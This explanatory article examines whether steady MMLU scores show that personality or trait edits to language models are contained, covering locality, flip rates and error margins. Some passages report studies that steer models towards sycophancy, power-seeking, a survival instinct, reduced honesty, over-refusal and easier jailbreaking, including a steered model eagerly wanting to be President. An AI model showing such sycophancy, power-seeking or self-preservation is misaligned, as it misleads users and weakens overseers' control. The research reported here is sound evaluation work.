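# Unchanged benchmark scores as evidence that a trait edit is contained

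## What does it mean for a trait edit to be contained?

A trait edit is a deliberate change to a lasting disposition of a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots), such as its personality, values or tone. Training shapes much of how a model behaves, but developers often want to change that behavior afterwards, for example to make a tutor more patient or an assistant less effusive. They usually want everything else about the model to stay the same. An edit is contained, or local, if it changes the intended trait and leaves other behavior as it was. Any further change in behavior is a side effect.

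Nobody can check containment on every possible input, so many researchers run a knowledge test before and after the edit, usually MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They take a steady score as a sign that the edit did not affect the rest of the model. Judging that inference requires a definition of containment, and the clearest one comes from a neighboring field, the editing of facts in models.

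One example of a trait edit is making a model more agreeable. Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use to describe personality (the others are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism). *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) links high agreeableness to empathy, patience and trust, and low agreeableness to suspicion, unfriendliness and even manipulation. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each in reply to a friend who has just helped someone out of a difficult situation and asks how they are feeling. In the agreeable reply, the person thanks the friend warmly and praises their kindness. In the disagreeable one, the person rejects the sympathy, denies owing anything and accuses the friend of trying to win their favor.

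### Three ways to make a model more agreeable

Activation steering acts while the model runs and does not touch its weights, the numbers that training has fixed. As the model processes text, each layer hands the next a long list of numbers, the activation h. Steering adds another list to it:

h' = h + αv

Here v is a direction associated with agreeableness, and α, the steering coefficient, sets how strongly the model is steered along it. To find v, researchers feed the model agreeable and disagreeable texts, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, did this with 5,000 replies of each kind from the BIG5-CHAT data. On an interview-style questionnaire, the agreeableness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, rose from 4.2 out of 5 to 4.5 when they added the direction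 and fell to 1.3 when they subtracted it. The score started high, so it had more room to fall than to rise. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steered a closely related trait, sycophancy, which is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Llama 2 endorsed an all-dessert diet when they added the sycophancy direction and warned about sugar and fat when they subtracted it. Someone who steers a model towards agreeableness therefore has reason to check whether it has also become more sycophantic.

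Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller dataset. Li and colleagues built a set of 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 for each Big Five trait, half showing a high level of the trait and half a low one. To make a model more agreeable, supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the agreeable replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses an agreeable and a disagreeable reply to the same message, and raises the probability of the agreeable one relative to the other. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 5.0 out of 5 for agreeableness in the high version and 1.2 in the low version, compared with 3.0 for the original model. These scores slightly overstate the effect of training, because the test prompts also named the trait and the level wanted. Such an instruction without any training produced scores of 4.9 and 2.4.

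Weight editing computes a correction to a few weights directly, from a handful of examples. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, borrowed a method that other researchers had built for facts. It treats a weight matrix W inside the model as a lookup table, in which a key k, standing for the subject of a sentence, goes in and a value comes out. Suppose the model should complete "The capital of France is" with "Marseille". The editor takes the key for "France", works out the value u that would lead to "Marseille", and replaces W with

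Ŵ = W + (u − Wk) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C records how keys vary and co-vary. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly u, so the lookup now returns the new value. For any other key q, the output shifts in the same direction, but only by the fraction kᵀC⁻¹q / (kᵀC⁻¹k), which is near zero when q has little in common with k. That is the mechanical reason to hope that a fact edit stays local.

To edit personality, Hwang and colleagues replaced the subject "France" with "I" and the city with a questionnaire answer. Each edit uses twelve prompts such as "I usually feel more persuaded by", which now leads to "factual" instead of "emotionally". They lowered agreeableness in a small Qwen model, and the rate at which GPT-4o found the trait in its replies fell from 0.83 to 0.65. "I" appears in far more kinds of sentence than "France" does, so more keys presumably lie close to the edited one. Plain steering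 affects even more inputs, since it adds the same αv whatever the user has asked.

### Locality, as fact editing defines it

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, begin by dividing a model's possible inputs in two. The scope of an edit contains the edited prompt and its near equivalents, such as paraphrases. Unrelated inputs are out of scope. A successful edit produces the new answer within the scope and the original model's answer outside it. Locality is the expected agreement between the two models on out-of-scope inputs:

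Loc(f\*, f) = E [ 1{ f\*(x) = f(x) } ], for x drawn from O

The original model is f, the edited model is f\*, and O is the set of out-of-scope inputs. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the two models' outputs match and 0 when they differ. A locality of 1 means the edit changed no outputs outside its scope, and a locality of 0.9 means it changed one in ten.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, use the example of a model with an outdated answer about the president of the United States. An edit should update that answer, and it should not disturb what the model says about the prime minister of the United Kingdom. The Marseille edit allows a fuller illustration. Suppose the editor tries five unrelated prompts on both models and gets these (invented) answers:

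| Prompt | Original model | Edited model | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Italy? | Rome | Rome | Yes |
| What is the chemical symbol for gold? | Au | Au | Yes |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | George Eliot | Yes |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | Sydney | Yes |
| What is the largest city in France? | Paris | Marseille | No |

Four of the five outputs match, so locality on this sample is 0.8. The answer about Australia is wrong, but it counts as a match because the model gave the same answer before the edit. The changed answer about the largest city is a side effect, because moving a capital does not change which city is largest.

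Five prompts are a small sample, but the full set of out-of-scope inputs is too large to run. As Wang and colleagues explain, researchers therefore fix a range of out-of-scope prompts in advance and measure agreement on those. Questions about gold and *Middlemarch* would make almost any edit look local, so some researchers pick out-of-scope prompts that are close in meaning to the edited one.

An edit can succeed fully at its own task and still fail this test. In one comparison, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned selected layers of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on new facts. The model gave the new answer 99.9% of the time, but its locality was about 1%. A weight-editing method called ROME matched that success rate and kept locality at 94%. Locality remains a standard measure, and *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) reports it for runs of a thousand edits to a Llama model. After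 those edits, one established method retained 97% of its new facts but had a locality of only 74%. The paper's own method scored 99% on both.

### MMLU and the retention check

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU as a test of what a model has learned from its training text. MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine, drawn largely from practice material for exams. The test set contains 14,079 of these questions, with at least 100 per subject. Each question has four options, one of which is correct. For example, one high school mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, and the options are 75, 76, 22 and 23.

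Each MMLU prompt contains a question and its options, sometimes after up to five solved examples, and ends with the word "Answer:". In a single step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tester takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice, so the model never has to write a sentence. In the mathematics example B is correct, and a model that puts 40% on B and less on each other letter gets the same full mark as one that puts 99% on B. The score is the percentage of questions on which the top letter is right. Guessing yields 25%. The largest GPT-3 model reached 43.9% in 2020, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 90%. They chose multiple choice partly because free text is hard to grade and has no standard measure. That made MMLU easy to run and repeat, but it also left out free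 text, where a model's manner mostly shows.

A retention check runs such a test twice, once on the original model and once on the edited one, and subtracts. If the test has N questions x₁ to x_N with correct answers y₁ to y_N, the accuracy of a model f is

A(f) = (1/N) Σ 1{ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ }

and the result of the check is A(f\*) − A(f). For their agreeable and disagreeable versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Bhandari and colleagues used questions from 11 subjects. The original scored 69.27%, the version steered towards agreeableness 68.35% and the version steered away from it 69.72%. The differences are −0.92 and +0.45 percentage points, and across all five traits they concluded that steering preserves the model's knowledge and reasoning. They took these scores at α = 4, the bottom of the range of 4 to 12 that they used in their experiments.

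The procedure varies between papers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check on 2,000 randomly chosen MMLU questions, using the same questions for every model and steering strength so that differences in scores can't come from some runs getting easier questions. Panickssery and colleagues sampled ten questions per subject, reduced the answer options to two, and recorded the average probability the model gave the correct answer. This measure can detect a loss of confidence even when the model's top choice stays the same.

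Some edits fail the retention check badly. When Li and colleagues used DPO to make the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct agreeable, its average score on MMLU and GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 54.0 to 34.9. Supervised fine-tuning for the same trait left it at 53.1. The check can therefore reveal severe damage to a model, so developers should not skip it.

### Two different comparisons

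Locality compares the two models' outputs with each other, while a retention check scores each model against an answer key and compares the totals. The five prompts in the table show how the two measures can differ. The original model gets four of five right and the edited model gets three, a drop of 20 points. Both models answer Sydney to the question about Australia, which counts as a match for locality but as an error for each model's accuracy. If the edit had changed Sydney to Canberra, locality would have fallen and accuracy would have risen. Gains like that can cancel losses elsewhere in the total.

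On any one set of questions, accuracy cannot change by more than the share of answers that changed, so if locality is perfect, the retention check must be zero. Inferring containment from a steady score relies on the converse, which is false because answers can change while accuracy stays the same.

The need for an answer key also limits a retention check to questions that have correct answers. MMLU, for example, cannot include a request for comments on a short story. A locality test could include one, because it needs only the two models' replies. Exact matching would be far too strict for free text, though, because a chatbot that samples its words at random will often give two different replies to the same request even without an edit.

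### Where does a trait stop?

It is easy to find inputs unrelated to a fact. The capital of France, for example, has no bearing on the symbol for gold. Agreeableness has no clear set of unrelated inputs, since it can show in feedback on an essay, the wording of a refusal or the way a model tells a user that their arithmetic is wrong. Hwang and colleagues call personality "inherently diffuse" for this reason. *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by tying each edit to a topic. An edited model might have to sound agreeable about the band Coldplay and answer as before about everything else. This gives the edit a clear scope, but it is a different task from making a model agreeable in general.

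The definition of locality does not settle what counts as in scope for a general edit. Suppose a student submits a weak essay and the edited model praises it more than the original did. The extra praise may be the warmth the developer intended or an unwanted loss of candor, and someone has to decide where the trait stops before the reply can be classified as in or out of scope. The question about the list from 25 to 100 raises no such doubt, because an agreeable model should still choose 76. That makes exam questions an attractive stand-in for "everything else", but they are also among the inputs where a change in agreeableness is least likely to show.

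## How do trait editing studies use benchmark scores?

The first benchmark for editing a model's personality adapted its task from fact editing. It kept the idea of locality, testing whether an edit changed the model's opinions on other subjects, but included no exam questions. Later researchers often ran a knowledge test instead. Some concluded only that the model had kept its knowledge, while others concluded that the edit had few side effects of any kind.

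### From other topics to exam questions

Mao and colleagues tied each edit to a single topic, so they could use drawdown, a score for how much an edit disturbs the model on other topics (lower is better). They calculated it from the probabilities that the edited model gave to opinions GPT-4 had written on 2,000 topics.

Mao and colleagues themselves pointed out a weakness in drawdown. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the best result, 0.22, went to SERAC, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and handles the edits with a small extra model. Describing the wanted personality in the prompt gave the worst result, 23.83. But SERAC's extra model had trouble producing complete sentences, so the researchers could not rate the personality of its text. The prompted model produced better text and showed the right trait about two-thirds of the time. Mao and colleagues concluded that scores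 based on prewritten text may be unreliable for edits to opinions.

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, tested a new method on the same data. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to recognize the personality requested in the prompt from the model's activations. They then edited the model by pushing its activations across the classifier's boundary at each new token. In one example, the prompt asked for an extravert's opinion of Murano, an island near Venice, and the edited model replied with sighs, shudders and complaints about tourists.

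Ju and colleagues used MMLU, not drawdown, to check whether the edit had harmed the model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.75% before editing and between 63.15% and 63.54% afterwards, depending on the target trait. The older Llama 2 7B Chat's score did not fall. Two rival methods lowered the newer model's score further. IKE, which puts worked examples in the prompt, lowered it by a little over four points, and MEND, which rewrites weights from a single example, lowered it by about five and a half.

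The switch from drawdown to MMLU is understandable, because Ju and colleagues' method changes the model's personality on every topic. There are no "other topics" on which its opinions should stay the same, so drawdown would penalize the edit for working. But MMLU can't replace drawdown as a check on the model's opinions, because its questions don't ask for any.

### MMLU in steering research

Steering researchers were already using MMLU by then. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards and away from seven behaviors, including sycophancy, hallucination (making things up), refusal and a survival instinct. They kept the steering coefficients small because larger ones had visibly damaged the model's writing. For the MMLU check, they used the 13-billion-parameter chat model and added or subtracted each behavior's direction with a coefficient of 1. The unsteered model gave the correct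 answer an average probability of 63%. The fourteen steered versions ranged from 57% to 65%, and the lowest figure came from subtracting the hallucination direction. They described the effect on MMLU as not significant but gave no significance test with the figures.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, found that steering directions computed by averaging activations often failed to change what the model wrote. They instead trained the direction so that adding it makes replies with the wanted behavior more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely, a method they call bi-directional preference optimization. They checked benchmark accuracy in Llama 2 7B Chat while steering four traits: power-seeking, wealth-seeking, a survival instinct, and a willingness to become less helpful, harmless and honest. On 1,710 questions, 30 per subject,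 accuracy was 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with it.

The scores were very steady, but two details limit what that shows. Cao and colleagues presumed that the four traits were independent of knowledge. If so, the scores should stay steady whatever else the directions change. They also ran MMLU with coefficients of 1 and −1, while some of their clearest examples use 2. When they asked the model whether it would like to be President of the United States, it praised the office without committing itself at a coefficient of 1, but said it definitely would at 2.

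A steering direction built from medical records, for example, may leak information about the patients through the steered model's replies. To reduce this risk, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PSA*, limit each example's influence on the direction and then add random noise. This gives a mathematical guarantee (differential privacy) that no single record changes the model's output by much. They used Panickssery and colleagues' MMLU design to test the same seven behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. The unsteered model scored 63.6%. Five of the seven private directions left the score within 1.3 points of that, but the refusal direction lowered it to 58.3%.

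Bhandari and colleagues checked the effects of Big Five steering on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, as well as on MMLU. The unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 84% on ARC-Challenge. Steering towards extraversion or away from openness reduced the score to 78%, while steering towards neuroticism raised it to 86%. They report a sample of 500 questions, but all eleven scores are even whole percentages, as they would be with a sample of 50. If the sample was 50, the six-point drop amounts to three fewer correct answers.

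The table lists the five MMLU checks and quotes the conclusion drawn from each. Panickssery and colleagues and Goel and colleagues report the average probability the model assigns to the correct answer out of two options. The other three report ordinary accuracy.

| Study | Traits | Model | MMLU sample | Before | After | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Seven, including sycophancy and refusal | Llama 2 13B Chat | 10 questions per subject | 63% | 57–65% | "does not significantly affect MMLU performance" |
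| Cao and colleagues | Four, including power-seeking | Llama 2 7B Chat | 30 questions per subject | 45.9% | 45.4–46.0% | "do not negatively impact the model's knowledge-wise capabilities" |
| Goel and colleagues | The same seven as Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | As in Panickssery and colleagues | 63.6% | 58.3–64.9% | "only a limited impact on general capabilities" |
| Ju and colleagues | Neuroticism, extraversion, agreeableness | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MMLU without solved examples | 64.75% | 63.15–63.54% | "minimal impact on the general reasoning and comprehension capabilities" |
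| Bhandari and colleagues | All Big Five traits | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Questions from 11 subjects | 69.27% | 67.06–69.72% | "preserves the model's reasoning and knowledge abilities" |

### How large a drop is too large?

None of the five studies specifies how large a drop in score would count as a failure. Ju and colleagues compare their method with others whose scores fell more. Bhandari and colleagues observe that nothing catastrophic happened. They decided in advance that fluency had to average at least 3.5 out of 5, but they set no minimum for MMLU or ARC. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) comes closer to setting a threshold, since it describes a method that stays within about three MMLU points of the original model as preserving the model's capabilities.

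The verdicts in the table would change if every study used a three-point limit on score drops. The edits in Cao et al. and Ju et al. would pass for every trait. Those in Bhandari et al. would pass on MMLU and fail on ARC for some traits. Several directions in Panickssery et al. would fail, with a worst drop of six points. The refusal edit in Goel et al. would also fail, with a drop of 5.3 points.

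The refusal result also depends on the choice of baseline. Goel and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of adding privacy, so they naturally compared their method with ordinary steering, which had already lowered the score for refusal from 63.6% to 59.5%. The added noise lowered it by another 1.2 points, to 58.3%, and lowered the scores for the other six behaviors by a point or less. "Limited" is a fair description of those drops. A developer deciding whether to steer at all would compare 58.3% with the unsteered 63.6%, and could reasonably conclude that a 5.3-point drop is not limited.

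The five-point drop is larger than it sounds because this version of the test has only two options. A model that knows nothing averages about 50%, so the unsteered model was only 13.6 points above guessing, and the private refusal direction removed about two-fifths of that margin. MEND, one of the rivals that Ju and colleagues used as an unfavorable contrast, lost about 5.5 points on a four-option test where guessing yields 25%, which is roughly a seventh of its margin. The comparison is rough because average probability and accuracy are different quantities, but it suggests that the private refusal direction's drop, which was described as limited, was more serious than MEND's.

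The refusal result also does not look like bad luck with the questions. When Panickssery and colleagues added their seven directions to the 13-billion-parameter model, five raised the score slightly, the refusal direction lowered it by four points, and the direction for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it by one. Goel and colleagues found the same split with ordinary steering in the 7-billion-parameter model. Averaging across all seven behaviors would have hidden this split.

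### Three claims from one number

The narrowest conclusion that researchers draw from a steady score is that the edit did not reduce the model's capability, meaning that the model still knows about as much and reasons about as well as before. Cao and colleagues claim only this, as do Bhandari and colleagues in their section on MMLU and ARC. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure this kind of capability, so the test suits the claim, whether or not the sample sizes are adequate. Cao and colleagues never said that their model's manner stayed the same, so it would be unfair to fault them for not showing it.

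Some studies make the broader claim that the edit did no general damage. Panickssery and colleagues mention only MMLU when they present their MMLU results, but in their closing discussion they say that steering has minimal harmful effects on the model's "overall performance capabilities". Goel and colleagues similarly use two-option exam questions to draw a conclusion about general-purpose capabilities, such as common sense and mathematics. Overall performance also includes writing clearly, following instructions and keeping to the point over several paragraphs, and a model can pick the right letter without doing any of these. Both groups had some further evidence, which makes the broader claim more plausible than it would be with MMLU alone. Panickssery and colleagues read many of the steered replies and found that the quality of the writing held up, and Goel and colleagues had GPT-4 rate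 replies to open-ended questions.

The broadest claim is that the edit had no side effects, or hardly any. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) offers a clear example. It describes edits that adapt a model to a particular user, and one of its appendices is about their side effects. The evidence is a set of four tests:

- BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions
- NaturalQuestions, which consists of factual questions that people typed into a search engine
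- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems
- a language test (NLI) in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another

Scores on these tests barely changed, and the appendix concludes that the edits have "low unintended side effects". All four tests have answer keys, so none would show whether a model had become more flattering, started refusing fewer dangerous requests or changed its political opinions.

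The appendix says at the start that it assesses side effects through general knowledge and reasoning, so anyone who reads all of it can see how narrow the measurement is. But someone who reads only the conclusion will probably take "side effects" to mean any unintended change. The phrase "general capabilities", which appears in most of these papers, can be misread in the same way, because it can mean either what MMLU measures or everything the model does well.

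### What else could researchers check?

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, offer a vocabulary for keeping such claims apart. They use the word specificity for the extent to which steering changes the target property and nothing else, and they divide it into three kinds:

- **General specificity:** the model still writes fluently and still does well on standard benchmarks.
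- **Control specificity:** behavior closely related to the target stays as it was.
- **Robust specificity:** that related behavior also holds up under unusual conditions, such as a deliberate attack.

Goyal and Daumé's main example is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Developers can steer the model to accept such requests and use MMLU to check whether it has kept its general knowledge. The closely related behavior is refusing harmful requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb. To test robustness, Goyal and Daumé combine the harmful request with a jailbreak, which is text written to trick the model into complying.

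The same scheme applies to a problem unrelated to refusal. Models sometimes ignore a document that the user has supplied and answer from memory. Steering can make them rely on the document more, but they should still answer correctly from memory when there is no document, and ignore a document that is irrelevant to the question. If a user asks who won the 1994 college basketball championship and supplies a text about the 1996 winner, a model that relies too much on documents will name the wrong team.

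Goyal and Daumé measure each kind of specificity with the same subtraction that a retention check uses. They apply it to MMLU accuracy to test general specificity, and to the share of harmful requests refused to test control specificity. The retention check's arithmetic is therefore sound, and researchers could keep it while applying it to more kinds of behavior.

Few had done so. Goyal and Daumé went through twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks and noted which kinds of specificity each had tested:

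| What the earlier work tested | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Fluency only | 5 |
| Benchmark scores only | 2 |
| Benchmark scores and related behavior | 1 |
| Related behavior only | 1 |
| None of these | 3 |

Eight of the twelve works tested general specificity in some form, two tested control specificity, and none tested robustness. In the one work that tested both benchmark scores and related behavior, the researchers steered a model to refuse harmful requests and checked whether the model also began to refuse harmless ones. The lack of robustness tests matters because, in Goyal and Daumé's own experiments, steering mostly left MMLU scores and ordinary refusals intact but made the models easier to jailbreak.

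Goyal and Daumé's tally is limited as evidence about trait edits. It covers a selection of twelve works, and some of them concern steering in general, such as a benchmark that rewards a model for mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge whether or not it is relevant. The categories are also coarse. Goyal and Daumé record Panickssery and colleagues as testing only benchmark scores, but Panickssery and colleagues also tested their sycophancy direction on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods, and found a small improvement from subtracting the direction. One could count this as a test of related behavior, since truthfulness is close to sycophancy.

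A researcher could check all three kinds of specificity in this framework and still miss a side effect. Suppose that making a model warmer also changes its political opinions. A benchmark like MMLU measures abilities, so it wouldn't detect this change, and few people would have listed political opinions in advance as closely related to warmth.

Researchers have continued to judge steering by general capability since Goyal and Daumé's tally. *CANS* (2026) presents a method for steering a model through selected neurons, with a "preservation budget" that limits how strongly it may intervene. Raising the budget strengthens the target behavior, with almost no loss of general capability in most settings. The paper also measures KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to possible outputs and is zero when those probabilities are identical. It recommends this measure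 because larger divergences went with larger losses of capability. Like locality, KL divergence compares the two models directly, and it could in principle also detect changes in tone or opinion, but *CANS* uses it to predict benchmark losses.

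## What can an unchanged score show?

A retention check is most useful for catching gross damage, such as the damage it caught after Li and colleagues' DPO training. An unchanged score is harder to interpret. Its value as evidence depends on how many questions the researcher asked, how many individual answers changed, and what the researcher wants to conclude.

### Damage that MMLU caught

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. A developer types a request, such as for the model to be funny, and the tool finds internal features linked to that behavior and changes their strength. They compared this with putting the request in the prompt. They used 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions, and asked two Llama models to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence of the replies out of 5.

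| Condition | Accuracy, 8B model | Coherence, 8B model | Accuracy, 70B model | Coherence, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 64.1% | 4.6 | 85.5% | 4.9 |
| Request in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 | 86.9% | 4.9 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 73.4% | 3.9 |

Auto Steer produced the requested behavior more strongly than prompting did, but it greatly reduced accuracy. The loss varied by request. The smaller model still got 60.8% of the questions right when steered to be concise, but only 24.7%, no better than guessing, when steered to be educational and accessible. Some of this loss may not be lost knowledge, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, because the model is broken whether it lacks the knowledge or can't deliver the answer.

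MMLU scores also differed between two ways of making Llama-3.3-70B more honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes methods that change a token's activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the activation to a fixed point well inside the honest side. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves it further the farther it is from the boundary, so an activation just short of the boundary barely changes. The unsteered model scored 82.2% on MMLU, compared with 78.9% under StMP and 65.8% under StTP.

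This happened because ordinary exam questions, though unrelated to honesty, produced activations near or below the boundary, and StTP pushed all those below it the full distance to the target. StTP did no such damage to a Qwen model. A judge rated the coherence of the two methods' replies in the honesty tests at 87 and 89 out of 100, so these ratings barely reflected the harm that showed up in the MMLU scores.

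A benchmark score can also stay almost the same when a model's writing becomes incoherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two small models towards six personas, including evil, humorous and defeatist ones. For every persona except hallucination, MMLU stayed within 0.5% of its original value, even when the steering was strong enough to make the models' writing incoherent. The test format may explain some of the contrast with Auto Steer. Bad writing isn't penalized when a model only has to give a letter, but Sprejer and colleagues required written reasoning, so it lowered scores. In their tests, the least coherent replies were right 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent 70% to 90%.

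Methods can also rank differently on different checks. Izawa and colleagues proposed steering only three attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens, instead of the main stream of activations that runs through the whole model. They measured perplexity, here meaning how unlikely the steered text is under the original model. When they amplified harmful personas, the three-head method did best on perplexity, but steering the main stream sometimes lowered MMLU scores less. A developer who relied on one of these measures might choose a method they would have rejected using the other.

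### Equal scores can hide changed answers

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 600 | 50 |
| Original model wrong | 50 | 300 |

Both models score 65%, but the edit turned 50 answers (5%) from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses a table of this kind to prove that accuracy can't guarantee stable answers to individual questions. Equal scores show only that the two groups are the same size, and the scores would still be equal if each group contained 5 questions or 300.

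Compressing a model can change many of its answers while barely changing its score. Developers usually compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it costs less to run. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) defines a flip as an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the paper's main comparison of six compression schemes on seven tests, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Across a wider range of models, one scheme flipped 8% to 16% of MMLU answers.

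The gains and losses nearly cancel because models are less confident in their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more easily. When the largest Llama 2 chat model was right, its top option led the runner-up by 76 percentage points on average, compared with 43 when it was wrong. One compression scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Without this difference, we would expect losses to outnumber gains, because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one-in-three chance of becoming correct.

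If the model had started with 600 right answers out of 1,000, at those rates it would lose 30 of them and change 53 of its wrong answers. If a third of those 53 became right, it would gain 18. The score would fall by only 1.2 points, even though 48 answers had switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that typically more than a third of changed wrong answers become right, which brings gains and losses even closer.

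In the larger models, the flips were accompanied by worse writing. After compression, the same Llama 2 model's rating on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 7.4 to 7.0 out of 10, although its MMLU accuracy changed by at most one point. Asked for a short story beginning with a particular sentence, the compressed model left the sentence out. Dutta and colleagues caution that flips are only a warning sign, and that a given user may never notice the difference. Later research supports using flips to measure how far two models have drifted apart. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes a study that linked flip rates to the distance between models' probabilities, based on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models.

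The arithmetic applies fully to trait edits, and the explanation for the cancelling probably does too, since any small disturbance should overturn the closest decisions first. The flip rates don't carry over, because compression introduces many small rounding errors, while plain steering pushes every activation in the same direction. If that push favored a certain kind of answer, such as the more cautious one, gains and losses might not balance. Researchers therefore need to count flips for their own edit, which takes almost no extra work because a retention check already produces both sets of answers.

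Some answers may flip without any edit. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models that make decisions, discusses flips caused by restarting a model, changing the software that runs it or grouping its inputs differently. Researchers can account for these flips by running the original model twice and measuring how often its answers differ. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. If 2% of answers differ between two runs of the original model and 10% differ between the original and the edited model, most of the flips in the second comparison come from the edit.

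### How many questions are enough?

A retention check uses a sample of possible questions, and another sample would give a slightly different result. To estimate the uncertainty, give each question a value of +1 if only the edited model gets it right, −1 if only the original does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these values is the change in accuracy. Let d be the share of questions with a value of +1 or −1, which is the flip rate. If gains and losses balance, the average is zero and each value has a variance of d. For n questions, the standard error of the change is then

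SE = √(d/n)

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing differences question by question whenever two models are tested on the same questions, because some questions are hard for both models and pairing removes that shared difficulty. Without pairing, the standard error is about √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the models' accuracy and n is the number of questions. This is usually much larger than the paired standard error.

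The table assumes a flip rate of 10%, within the range Dutta and colleagues found on MMLU. The third column assumes both models score 65%. Published checks have used the three smaller sample sizes.

| Questions | 95% margin, same questions for both models | 95% margin, different questions for each model | Smallest drop a paired check would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | ±4.7 points | ±10.1 points | 6.8 points |
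| 570 | ±2.6 points | ±5.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 1,710 | ±1.5 points | ±3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 14,079 (full test) | ±0.5 points | ±1.1 points | 0.7 points |

A benchmark can have enough questions to detect a large loss but too few to rule out a moderate one. On a sample of 171 questions, the smaller model lost 18 points under Auto Steer. The margin of error would have been about 10 points even if half of all answers had flipped, so the sample was large enough to detect that loss. But if the score had stayed flat on those questions, a real loss of 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

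The margin depends on the flip rate as well as the sample size. At a flip rate of 20%, the margin for 1,710 questions grows from 1.5 points to 2.1. Readers cannot work out the paired margin if a paper reports two accuracies but no flip rate.

These figures don't apply to MMLU checks that record the average probability of the correct answer, as Panickssery and colleagues and Goel and colleagues did. In those checks, each question contributes a fraction instead of +1, −1 or 0, so the margin depends on how much the change in probability varies from question to question. If the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, 570 questions give a margin of ±0.8 points. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the margin is ±2.5 points. Those studies found drops of 4 to 6 points for some behaviors, which would exceed the margin in both cases.

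Written reasoning creates the opposite problem, because a model that samples its words may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this sampling noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. Researchers can reduce the sampling noise by collecting several answers per question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten.

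### "No significant difference" does not mean "equivalent"

Suppose an edited model scores 3 points lower than the original on 171 questions, again with a flip rate of 10%. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 7.7 points to a gain of 1.7. Because the interval includes zero, a researcher could truthfully report that the difference is not significant, even though it also includes losses that most developers would find unacceptable. A smaller sample widens the interval, which makes a "not significant" result easier to get.

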